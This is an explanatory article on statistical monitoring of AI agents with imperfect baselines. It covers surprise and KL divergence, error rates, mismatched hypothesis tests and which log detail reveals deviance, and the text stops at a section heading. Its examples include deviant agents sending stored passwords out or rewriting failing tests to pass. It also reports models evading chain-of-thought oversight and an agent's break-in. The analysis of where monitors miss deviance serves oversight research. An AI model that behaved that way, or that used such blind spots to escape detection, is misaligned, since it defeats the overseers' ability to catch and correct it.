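# Detecting deviant AI agent behavior with imperfect predictive models of the agent

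## What an agent monitor compares, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as reading a file or sending a web request, and gets the result of each action before choosing the next. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM). The model writes a call to a tool, a program executes it, and the result goes back to the model as text. An agent can work like this for hours with nobody watching, so the overseer (whoever is responsible for the agent's conduct) often relies on a monitor, a program that follows the run and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

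A monitor can compare what an agent does with a model of how it normally behaves. Such models tend to be poor. The overseer of a coding agent may know little more than that the agent usually reads before it writes and seldom contacts outside servers. This may be enough to notice some of the departures that matter, even though it is too little to predict the agent's next command. It is hard to say which departures the monitor can notice, and how many false alarms it will raise in doing so.

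### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program's date test fails and to fix the program. The agent makes five tool calls. The last column shows invented probabilities from a rough model of the agent that predicts only tool names.

| Step | Action | Observation | Probability of this tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the test file | The test's code | 1/2 |
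| 2 | Search for the date function | One match | 1/4 |
| 3 | Read the file with the match | The function's code | 1/2 |
| 4 | Write a corrected version | File saved | 1/4 |
| 5 | Send a request to an outside server | A short reply | 1/64 |

The trajectory is the record of this run: the task, the actions and the observations, in order. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a method for judging runs while they are still going on, write the trajectory up to step $t$ as

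$$H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t),$$

where $o_0$ is the user's request, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what came back. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, add a third item to each step, the text in which the agent plans its action. How much of this an overseer actually has depends on the logging. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, separate logs that keep the inputs and results of each call from logs that keep only identifiers, times and status. With the second kind, step 5 is a request to somewhere, carrying something.

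The agent's policy, $p(a_t \mid H_{t-1})$, is the rule by which it picks its next action given what has happened so far. The rule is usually probabilistic, so the same request can produce a different trajectory the next time. Sadhuka and colleagues treat even the number of steps as random. The baseline, $q$, is the overseer's model, however rough, of the agent's normal behavior, whether good or bad. The last column of the table comes from such a baseline. A baseline is different from a reference policy, which the overseer trusts to behave acceptably and uses as a standard for the agent. The reference policy might be an older agent with a long clean record.

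### Why the baseline is rough

The arguments of a tool call are free text, so the possible next actions are practically unlimited, and most of the exact commands an agent issues are new to it. Overseers respond by describing behavior in less detail. One description in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a whole run to ten numbers, including its length, the number of distinct tools, the number of immediate repeats, and the share of calls to tools whose names contain a word such as "send" or "delete". Nobody could reconstruct a run from these numbers, but some deviant runs may still stand out in them.

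An overseer could instead read the visible reasoning an agent writes as it works through a problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now common for one language model to review another's actions, reasoning, or both. But the reasoning is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its pre-release model tests, reports that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

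OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also finds that base models that predict text better reason better without writing anything down, and that some later training makes models better able to control what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI rightly calls both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in ordinary use. Still, overseers who have relied on reading a model's reasoning now have a greater need for a check that uses only its actions. That check also has to be automatic. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who studied an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a library of AI models, and concluded that agents produce more activity than people can realistically monitor without AI.

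### Learning what is normal, or listing what is forbidden

A monitor can work without a baseline by checking each action against a list of rules, such as "no outgoing request may contain a stored password". When it raises an alarm, the broken rule is the explanation, and a well-written rule seldom causes a false alarm. However, the monitor misses any bad act that nobody thought to write a rule against.

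A monitor that learns what is normal has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of detecting cyberattacks, builds a separate baseline for each person, device or service. It can raise an alarm when, for example, a service sends data to a destination it has never contacted before, without needing a rule that names the destination. According to the study, no other approach can reveal attackers who have valid credentials and use only legitimate tools. That seems too strong, because a rule can also forbid a particular combination of permitted acts if somebody foresaw it. With agents, such combinations are hard to foresee. The agent in the example is allowed to use all four tools, and whether step 5 is a problem depends on the address and the contents.

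An alarm from a monitor that works without a list of bad behaviors shows only that the agent's behavior is unlike what came before, not that it is bad. Here, a departure is behavior that is statistically unusual under the baseline. Deviance is behavior that the overseer would object to; AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions mistakes, attempts at unauthorized actions and the pursuit of a strategy nobody approved. Behavior can be a departure, deviance, both or neither.

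| | Acceptable | Objectionable (deviance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual (departure)** | The agent consults a documentation site for the first time, because the project uses a new library | The agent sends the project's stored passwords to an unknown address |
| **Usual** | The agent reads a failing test and corrects the code | The agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, as it has in many earlier runs |

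The overseer wants to know which column of this table a behavior belongs in, but a baseline gives information about its row. Acceptable novelty (top left) causes false alarms. The bad habit (bottom right) causes misses, and collecting more of the agent's past runs does not fix them, because each further run containing the habit makes it look more normal. A trusted reference policy can help with these misses if it seldom rewrites tests.

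Published work does not always draw the line here. Liu and colleagues label a run anomalous if the agent completes the task but takes redundant steps, such as going from A to B and back to A. Some agents would do this routinely, and many overseers would not mind. Sadhuka and colleagues try to flag runs that will end in a wrong answer. That is a different target again, because an agent can fail while acting honestly, or succeed by means the overseer would forbid. Detection figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the monitor had to detect.

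### Counting the errors

A typical monitor computes a score for each run and flags the run if the score passes a threshold. It is wrong when it flags an acceptable run (a false alarm) or fails to flag a deviant one (a miss). The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that the monitor flags. The detection rate, also called power or recall, is the share of deviant runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are deviant.

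The invented counts below are for 1,000 runs, of which 50 are deviant and 950 acceptable, under one monitor with three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Deviant runs flagged | Acceptable runs flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 19 | 50% | 2% | 57% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Low | 48 | 380 | 96% | 40% | 11% |

Lowering the threshold catches more deviance and flags more innocent runs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this exchange, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the detection rate on the vertical axis and one point for each possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, compresses the curve into one number. *LxCIM* (2025), a paper on measures of this kind, puts it in symbols as

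$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}[s(X^+) > s(X^-)].$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen deviant run $X^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen acceptable run $X^-$. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Connecting the three points in the table and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91. This is high, but it doesn't account for how rare deviance is. Acceptable runs outnumber deviant ones by 19 to 1, so seven in ten alarms at the middle threshold are false, and precision would be even lower if deviance were rarer. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns for this reason that the ROC curve can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. The AUROC also calls for caution because about 0.59 of the 0.91 comes from the part of the curve where the monitor flags more than 40% of acceptable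 runs, and hardly any overseer would run it there.

For an agent, the false-alarm rate should be measured over the whole run. If a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones, it will flag about 40% of acceptable 50-action runs, assuming the errors are independent. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore define the rate as the probability that the score crosses the threshold at any point during an acceptable run, whatever its length.

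The timing of an alarm also matters in long runs. The detection delay is the number of actions between the first deviant action and the alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues want it short mainly to save money. On one dataset, stopping doomed runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Liu and colleagues propose returning the agent to its state before the first wrong step and letting it try again. This works for a bad edit to a file, but it can't undo the harm if the agent has sent out passwords, even when the alarm comes immediately afterwards, with a delay of zero. To prevent that harm, the monitor has to score the agent's request to send them before the program executes it.

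### Surprise, entropy and KL divergence

Many of the scores that monitors use start from surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the baseline gave to the action taken:

$$\text{surprise}(a) = -\log_2 q(a).$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The five actions of the coding agent have surprises of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 6 bits. They add up to 12, and the outside request accounts for half. (Variants of the score correct for actions that are surprising only because many things could have happened.)

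Entropy is average surprise when the probabilities are the true ones. As Toussaint (2024), in *Entropy, Information, Cross-Entropy & ML as Minimal Description Length*, stresses, it is a property of the distribution and not of any single event:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a).$$

An agent that always does the same thing has zero entropy, while one that chooses evenly among many actions has high entropy, and even the best model can't predict it well.

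Now let the baseline be wrong. A two-outcome case, with numbers from *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence*, is enough to show the effect. Suppose that at each step the agent either makes an outside request or does not, that it really makes one with probability 0.1, and that the baseline puts the probability at 0.01. The agent's entropy is

$$H(p) = 0.1 \times 3.32 + 0.9 \times 0.15 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

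The overseer, who works from the baseline, measures a larger average surprise, the cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 q(a) = 0.1 \times 6.64 + 0.9 \times 0.014 \approx 0.68 \text{ bits}.$$

The difference between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise per action that comes from using the wrong model:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = H(p,q) - H(p) \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}.$$

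It is also the average evidence per action that the agent follows $p$ rather than $q$. If the actions are independent, about 48 of them yield ten bits, which multiplies the odds in favor of $p$ by roughly a thousand.

KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, but it is not symmetric. Swapping the numbers, so that the agent makes requests with probability 0.01 and the baseline assigns them 0.1, lowers the divergence to about 0.10 bits. The divergence a monitor computes is therefore larger when an agent starts doing something rare than when it stops doing something ordinary, such as running the tests before it finishes. If the agent takes an action to which the baseline assigns a probability of zero, both the surprise and the divergence are infinite.

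During a run, an overseer can measure average surprise, which estimates $H(p,q)$, the sum of entropy and divergence. In the example, 0.47 of the 0.68 bits come from variation in the agent's own behavior and would remain under a perfect baseline. The overseer cannot separate the two parts without knowing $p$, and uses a rough baseline because $p$ is unknown. So a high average alone does not show that the agent has changed, since the agent may be erratic or the baseline may always have been this inaccurate.

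## How a baseline that predicts badly can still detect a change

An overseer who cannot separate entropy from divergence can still compare a run's average surprise with the average in earlier runs. Let $p$ be the agent's normal behavior and $d$ its deviant behavior, each written as probabilities for the next action. Under a baseline $q$, the average surprise per action is

$$H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q) \ \text{ in normal runs}, \qquad H(d) + D(d \,\|\, q) \ \text{ in deviant runs}.$$

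A monitor that adds up surprise can detect the deviance if average surprise is higher in deviant runs than in normal runs by more than chance variation would explain. Neither average has to be small. A baseline that predicts the agent badly has a large $D(p \,\|\, q)$, which adds surprise to every normal run, but the overseer can allow for this by raising the threshold.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses the same decomposition to explain why even accurate models can fail to detect a change. Image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign less surprise to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs from CIFAR-10. The pictures of house numbers are simpler and have lower entropy, which can outweigh the divergence even if the model describes its own data perfectly.

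### An example with four actions

Suppose a coding agent has four kinds of action and picks each action independently of what came before. The last row of the table gives surprise in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Read | Search | Write | External call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal agent, $p$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Deviant agent, $d$ | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
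| Baseline, $q$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Surprise under $q$ | 1.204 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 2.303 |

This is a poor baseline. It gives reading, searching and writing the same probability, so it offers no help in guessing which comes next, and it overstates external calls tenfold. Now add up the surprise over a run of $n$ steps that contains $k$ external calls. Each step contributes at least 1.204, and each external call contributes a further $\ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.099$:

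$$S = 1.204\,n + 1.099\,k.$$

The first term is the same for runs of equal length, so ranking those runs by surprise is the same as ranking them by their number of external calls. The tenfold error affects only the multiplier 1.099. Any other baseline would rank the runs identically if it gave the three common actions equal probability and external calls a lower probability.

The decomposition looks strange here:

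| | Entropy | Divergence from baseline | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal agent | 1.123 | 0.092 | 1.215 |
| Deviant agent | 1.226 | 0.033 | 1.259 |

Because the baseline overstates external calls, it describes the deviant agent better than the normal one. The deviance is still detectable because entropy rises by more than divergence falls. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect of entropy in an image model trained on real pictures and tested on random noise. The AUROC approached 1 as the variance of the noise, and therefore its entropy, increased. The paper cautions that an entropy difference alone doesn't guarantee a gap in surprise, because the divergence term is uncontrolled.

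The gap in the example is only 0.044 nats per step, which is too small to detect reliably from a single step. By a standard result restated in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2022), the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to at least one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. That distance is 0.04 here, so the two error probabilities on one step add up to at least 0.96, even for an overseer who knows $p$ and $d$ exactly.

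Longer runs help because the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that two random draws come out in the same order as their averages. Applied to summed surprise over $n$ independent steps, their bound becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \ \geq\ 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n\mu^2},$$

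where $\mu$ is the gap per step and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one step's surprise in normal runs plus the variance in deviant runs. With $\mu = 0.044$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.069$, a run of 320 steps has an AUROC of at least 0.89. The true value is higher, since Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions of the most awkward shape.

Exact binomial sums are more accurate. Over 320 steps, the normal agent averages 3.2 external calls and the deviant agent averages 16.

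| Alarm at this many external calls | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 0.54% (1 in 180) | 98.0% |
| 11 or more | 0.046% (1 in 2,200) | 92.8% |
| 13 or more | 0.0027% (1 in 37,000) | 81.4% |
| 32 or more | practically 0 | 0.018% (1 in 5,500) |

With an alarm at 11 calls, a baseline that can't predict the next action catches about 93% of deviant runs and wrongly flags about one normal run in 2,200. It needs the long run to reach these rates. Over only 32 steps, an alarm at three or more calls would catch 21% of deviant runs and wrongly flag 0.4% of normal ones.

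### Why the threshold has to come from observed runs

The last row of the table shows what happens if the overseer treats the baseline's probabilities as accurate. The baseline gives a 10% chance of an external call at each step, or an expected 32 calls in 320 steps, so 20 calls would seem reassuringly low. An alarm set at 32 calls would miss almost every deviant run, and an overseer who wanted few false alarms would set the threshold even higher.

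Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. A baseline that gives external calls a probability of 0.001 and the other actions 0.333 each would rank runs exactly as before. But an alarm set to go off at four or more external calls would do so in 40% of normal runs, because the agent actually makes such calls 1% of the time. Using the baseline's probabilities, we would expect a false alarm in only about one normal run in 3,000.

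*Soft Covering via Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which studies detectors that assume a wrong model, builds this point into its definitions: it computes both error probabilities under the true distributions, whatever the detector assumes. An overseer who doesn't know the true distributions can estimate the false-alarm rate by scoring past normal runs and looking at how high the scores go. This takes no examples of deviance. (How to choose the threshold from such runs, and how many it takes, comes up again with methods for adding up evidence.)

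Past runs also show variation that the binomial calculation leaves out. Suppose half of the agent's normal tasks involve external calls at a rate of 0.2% per step and the other half at 1.8%. The average is still 1%, but an alarm at 11 calls flags 1.6% of normal runs, about 35 times as many as the binomial calculation predicts. Nearly all of these false alarms come from the tasks with the higher rate. Real agents may vary by more or less than this, so measurements of their stability matter when choosing a baseline. The overseer should set the threshold using whole runs from the full mix of tasks, because an average rate per step doesn't show how much the tasks differ.

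### When the monitor detects nothing

Suppose the overseer knows nothing about the agent and gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25. Every action then has a surprise of 1.386 nats, every run of the same length gets the same score, and the monitor can't tell normal from deviant runs at all. The deviant agent still makes five times as many external calls, and the log still records them, but the score throws this information away. To repair it, the overseer only has to know that external calls are rarer than the other actions. Getting this backwards would be worse than knowing nothing. If the baseline put external calls above 0.25 and split the rest equally, deviant runs would score lower than normal ones. (Deviance can also lower surprise under a sensible baseline, for example when an agent repeats one common action.)

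A better score doesn't help if the description of behavior leaves out what changed. Suppose the deviant agent still makes external calls 1% of the time but now puts stored passwords in them. In a log of tool names, the divergence between normal and deviant behavior is zero, even after a million steps. Any monitor that uses only this log will therefore flag deviant runs exactly as often as normal ones.

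The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If $T$ is any way of summarizing actions, such as dropping their arguments or merging categories, then

$$D(Td \,\|\, Tp) \ \leq\ D(d \,\|\, p),$$

where $Tp$ and $Td$ are the distributions of the summaries. *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022), a physics paper, puts the consequence plainly: processing cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish. Pensia and colleagues state the inequality for a whole family of divergences that includes this one.

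How much a summary loses depends on what it merges. These are the divergences for the four-action example:

| What the log distinguishes | $D(d \,\|\, p)$ in nats per step |
|---|---|
| All four actions | 0.0416 |
| External call or anything else | 0.0413 |
| Read, search, or "writes or sends something" | 0.0041 |
| Only that an action took place | 0 |

Reducing each action to a yes-or-no answer about external calls loses less than 1% of the divergence. The third description has more categories, yet it loses 90% because it groups the rare external calls with the common writes. An overseer using it would need roughly ten times as many steps to collect the same evidence.

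Pensia and colleagues prove that a good yes-or-no question always exists for telling two known distributions apart. If $n$ full observations are enough, then on the order of $n \log n$ answers to that question are enough too. A natural but badly chosen question can require on the order of $n^2$ answers. One of their examples applies easily to agents. Suppose a deviant agent spends 1% of its steps on an action that a normal agent never takes. If the log records this action separately, an overseer can detect the deviance after hundreds of steps. If the log merges it with a common action that also becomes slightly more frequent, detection takes on the order of ten thousand steps. So an overseer can use a coarse description, but needs some idea of which rare actions to keep separate.

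### Likelihood-ratio tests with the wrong probabilities

In the example, a bad baseline did almost as well as a perfect one could have. If the overseer knew both $p$ and $d$, no test would catch more deviant runs at the same false-alarm rate than a likelihood-ratio test, which adds up $\ln (d(a)/p(a))$ over the run and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Here a read adds −0.051 to the total, a search −0.059, a write 0 and an external call 1.609, so this test also does little more than count external calls.

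Summed surprise is a likelihood-ratio test that uses $q$ as the model of normal behavior and uniform choice as the model of deviant behavior. This is because $-\ln q(a)$ equals $\ln (u(a)/q(a))$ apart from a constant, where $u$ gives every action the same probability. Neither model is accurate. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) analyzes tests of this kind, in which fixed distributions $q$ and $r$ stand in for the true $p$ and $d$. It measures performance by error exponents. An error probability with exponent $E$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-nE}$ over $n$ observations, so a test with a larger exponent needs less data.

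The wrong test keeps the best possible exponents if $q$ and $r$ are both tilted versions of the true distributions, meaning that each is proportional to

$$p(a)^{1-\lambda}\, d(a)^{\lambda}$$

for some number $\lambda$. The wrong score is then a multiple of the right score plus a constant. As long as the multiple is positive, the two scores rank runs identically, and only the threshold has to move. With a log that records only whether each action is an external call, any wrong pair meets this condition if $r$ makes external calls more likely than $q$ does. With two possible outcomes, every score amounts to a count.

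With four actions, the surprise score doesn't quite match the ideal score, which also takes account of reads and searches. If the overseer holds the false-alarm rate at a fixed level, the exponent for misses is at best $D(p \,\|\, d)$, which is 0.0250 here. The surprise score reaches 0.0247, only slightly below that, but this again depends on the threshold. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2020) show in *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing* that for long runs the threshold has to be just beyond the average score of normal behavior, computed under the true $p$. If it is on the wrong side of that average, the false-alarm exponent is zero, and extending the run doesn't make false alarms rarer.

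When the wrong score ranks runs differently from the right one, the overseer loses some of the exponent for good and needs longer runs. Even small errors in the assumed probabilities can make a test much worse than its designer expects. Suppose the true distribution lies within a divergence $\varepsilon$ of the assumed one. In the worst case the exponent is approximately

$$\hat{E} \approx E - \sqrt{\theta\,\varepsilon},$$

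where $E$ is the exponent the test would have if its assumptions were true and $\theta$ depends on the test. Because of the square root, cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the loss only to a tenth. One of the paper's examples assumes that some event occurs 10% of the time under one hypothesis and 80% under the other, which gives an exponent of 0.347. If the 10% is really 11.4%, the divergence is only 0.001 nats, but the exponent for false alarms falls to 0.301. After 50 observations, false alarms are about ten times as common as the overseer had calculated. They may still be rare enough, but a false-alarm rate calculated from the baseline deserves little trust even when the baseline is nearly right.

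A monitor that follows a live run may not want to wait for a fixed number of steps. It can add up $\ln (r(a)/q(a))$ as it goes, and stop when the total reaches an upper limit (deviant) or a lower one (normal). On average the total has to rise in deviant runs and fall in normal ones, which requires

$$D(d \,\|\, r) < D(d \,\|\, q) \quad\text{and}\quad D(p \,\|\, q) < D(p \,\|\, r).$$

Deviant behavior must be closer to the assumed deviant model than to the baseline, and normal behavior must be closer to the baseline. Both models can still be far from the truth. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that a sequential test that meets these conditions can match the best error exponents, although the test's right limits again depend on the true distributions. If the condition for normal or deviant behavior is reversed, the probability of error in runs of that kind tends to one as the limits move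 outwards.

The four-action example fails this test. With uniform choice as the deviant model, the total falls on average by 0.171 nats per step in normal runs and by 0.127 in deviant runs. A sequential monitor with wide limits would therefore end up classifying both kinds of run as normal, even though the same score separates them well after exactly 320 steps. Choosing the zero point from data fixes this. The midpoint between the average surprise per step in normal runs and in deviant runs is 1.237 nats. If the monitor subtracts this from the surprise of each step, the total drifts down by 0.022 nats per step in normal runs and up by 0.022 in deviant runs.

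Molloy (2020), in *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis*, finds that the condition on $d$ also governs the detection of a change partway through a sequence. If the condition holds and the threshold is high, the worst average delay is at most about the threshold divided by the upward drift. A wrong model can therefore still detect the change, but late. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) likewise reports that delays grow by an amount that depends on the difference between two KL divergences. In simulations of yes-or-no events in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), a standard detector designed around event rates that were each too high by 0.1 did substantially worse, at every rate the paper tried, than a method that needs no advance knowledge of the rates.

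All of these tests use some guess about deviant behavior, even if the guess is only that it is uniform. An overseer with no guess could use Hoeffding's test, which computes the divergence of the run's observed action frequencies from the baseline and flags the run if that divergence is large. This test relies much more heavily on the baseline than adding up surprise does. In the example, normal behavior has a divergence of 0.092 from the baseline and deviant behavior only 0.033, so in long runs Hoeffding's test would flag the normal agent first. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas find more generally that small errors in the baseline hurt Hoeffding's test at least as much as a likelihood-ratio test with the same false-alarm exponent.

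Even with an accurate baseline, Hoeffding's test becomes noisier as the number of categories grows. *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2009) shows that in long normal runs, $n$ times the measured divergence has a variance of $(N-1)/2$, where $N$ is the number of categories. The standard deviation is 1.2 nats with four categories and about 7 with 100. Over 320 steps, the deviance in the example adds about 13 nats. This is about eleven standard deviations in a log with four categories, but only about two in a log with 100 if the extra categories carry no information about the deviance. Merging categories can therefore improve detection in runs of limited length, even though, by the data-processing inequality, it never adds information.

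### What past behavior can rule out under new conditions

So far, the normal agent's probabilities have stayed the same. But when its circumstances change, its behavior may change for good reasons, and old frequencies then predict it poorly. An overseer might hope to predict it better by reasoning from the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how accurate such predictions can be.

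They assume an agent that always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to its internal model of the world. The overseer can't inspect this model but can watch the agent's decisions and their consequences. The agent is grounded, which means its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the overseer has watched the agent. Then something in the environment changes. Many internal models fit everything the overseer has seen, and they may lead to different decisions under the new conditions.

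The agent is *weakly predictable* in the new situation if the overseer can rule out at least one decision because no model that fits the observations makes that decision the best choice. The agent is *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains. A monitor can use weak predictability. If an agent has 50 options and the overseer can exclude one, the overseer may not be able to predict which of the other 49 the agent will choose, but an agent that takes the excluded option has broken one of the assumptions. For example, it may be pursuing a different goal or misunderstanding its environment.

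Theorem 1 of the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision after a change that fixes some variable at a particular value. In the simplest case, the overseer compares two decisions using past cases where the variable happened to have that value. The overseer counts each decision's utility in those cases, then assumes zero utility in all other cases for the favored decision and full utility for its rival. If the favored decision still has higher utility, the overseer can rule out the rival. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the overseer can rule out nothing, because for any pair there are two internal models that fit all the data and favor opposite decisions.

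The paper illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The overseer knows how earlier patients with different blood pressures responded to each. The AI must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a value that only 40% of the earlier patients had naturally. Half of that 40% recovered with treatment A, and all of them recovered with treatment B.

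| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with that blood pressure, as a share of all patients | 20% | 40% |
| Patients with another blood pressure, whose response to the change is unknown | 60% | 60% |
| Possible recovery rate with the second drug | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

B looks better, but the ranges overlap. B's recovery rate could be as much as 0.4 lower than A's, and A's could be as much as 0.8 lower than B's. The paper writes these bounds as −0.4 and −0.8, and because both are negative, the overseer can't exclude either treatment. The paper also constructs two internal models that agree on every past observation but differ on the new patients. One predicts that B would cure 80% of them and A 20%, while the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A.

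The overseer could rule out A if more than two-thirds of the earlier patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally and the recovery rates were still 50% and 100%. Watching the agent in several environments also tightens the bounds. Weaker assumptions loosen them, to −0.55 and −0.88 if the agent's internal model may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but nobody specifies how, past behavior provides no information about its choice (Theorem 3).

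These are worst-case results because they count every internal model that fits the data as possible, however contrived. An overseer who can't rule out a decision may still have good reason to think it unlikely. In other respects the paper's assumptions favor the overseer, who sees the consequences and utility of each decision and has watched the agent try every option, which is far more information than a log of tool names contains.

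Moving an agent to a different project can cause false alarms. Suppose a company moves its coding agent to a project whose tests run on a remote server. External calls rise from 1% to 5% of steps, and the alarm, which is set to go off at 11 calls, does so in 93% of runs, even though all of them are acceptable. The overseer can't tell from the old logs whether a well-behaved agent would make this many external calls in the new project, so they have to collect and check new runs there before they can rely on the alarm.

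## Choosing what the baseline describes: tool sequences, arguments or outcomes

An overseer who collects runs also has to choose the baseline's grain, which is the level of detail at which it describes behavior. At a useful grain, normal runs look much alike and deviant runs look different. Coarser descriptions tend to make normal runs look more alike, but by the data-processing inequality they can also hide deviance.

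The table runs from coarse to fine, for a coding agent that repairs programs.

| Grain | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and resource use | Success on a task the agent has always failed; a run that costs ten times the usual amount | How the agent got its result |
| Counts of action types | Far more external calls than usual | A harmful order of ordinary actions |
| Order of tool calls | An external call straight after reading a file | Harmful arguments in an ordinary sequence |
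| Arguments | An unknown address, or a file outside the project | Harmful contents in a field whose wording always varies |
| Full text | Stored passwords in the body of a request | Little in principle, but nearly every run is new, so novelty means nothing |

### Outcomes and resource use

An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will achieve without knowing how it will do so. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

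Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online encyclopedia entry, compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. Suppose the observer knows only the rules of chess and gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Every move by either player then has a surprise of 4.3 bits, so a monitor that adds up surprise can't tell the two apart, although their game results would distinguish them within a few games. Even if the observer knows more about chess, a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer overlooked, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The same problem arises in monitoring a capable agent, since an unusual action may be a good idea that the overseer didn't have.

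Chess also shows how much data an outcome-level baseline needs. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), a blog post on chess research, a 100-point lead in Elo rating predicts that the stronger player will score 64% of the available points. One game gives almost no evidence about whether a rating is right. But over 100 games without draws, the weaker player should win about 36, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so 60 wins would be five standard deviations above that. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, a set of lecture slides, treats cheating in chess partly as a question of how unusual it is for this person to do this well. The slides compare the inference to deciding that a cyclist can't have climbed a hill that fast without doping, rather than testing the cyclist's blood.

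For an AI agent, an outcome-level baseline could flag a string of successes on tasks the agent usually fails, which might mean it has found the answer key, or a string of failures on tasks it usually completes. But it would miss an agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes, because a passing test is the expected outcome. The overseer also learns the outcome only after the run ends, which is too late to prevent harm.

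Agents' outcomes are also less dependable than Deep Blue's. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task from two benchmarks. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, many of which involve web browsing, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as

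$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs scores only 0.36. Averaged over tasks, scores were low for all models, including the newest. One unexpected failure is therefore weak evidence of anything. Resource use varied a lot between runs of the same task too, especially on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable as tasks got harder. An alarm for unusual cost would need a wide margin.

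### Which tools, and in what order

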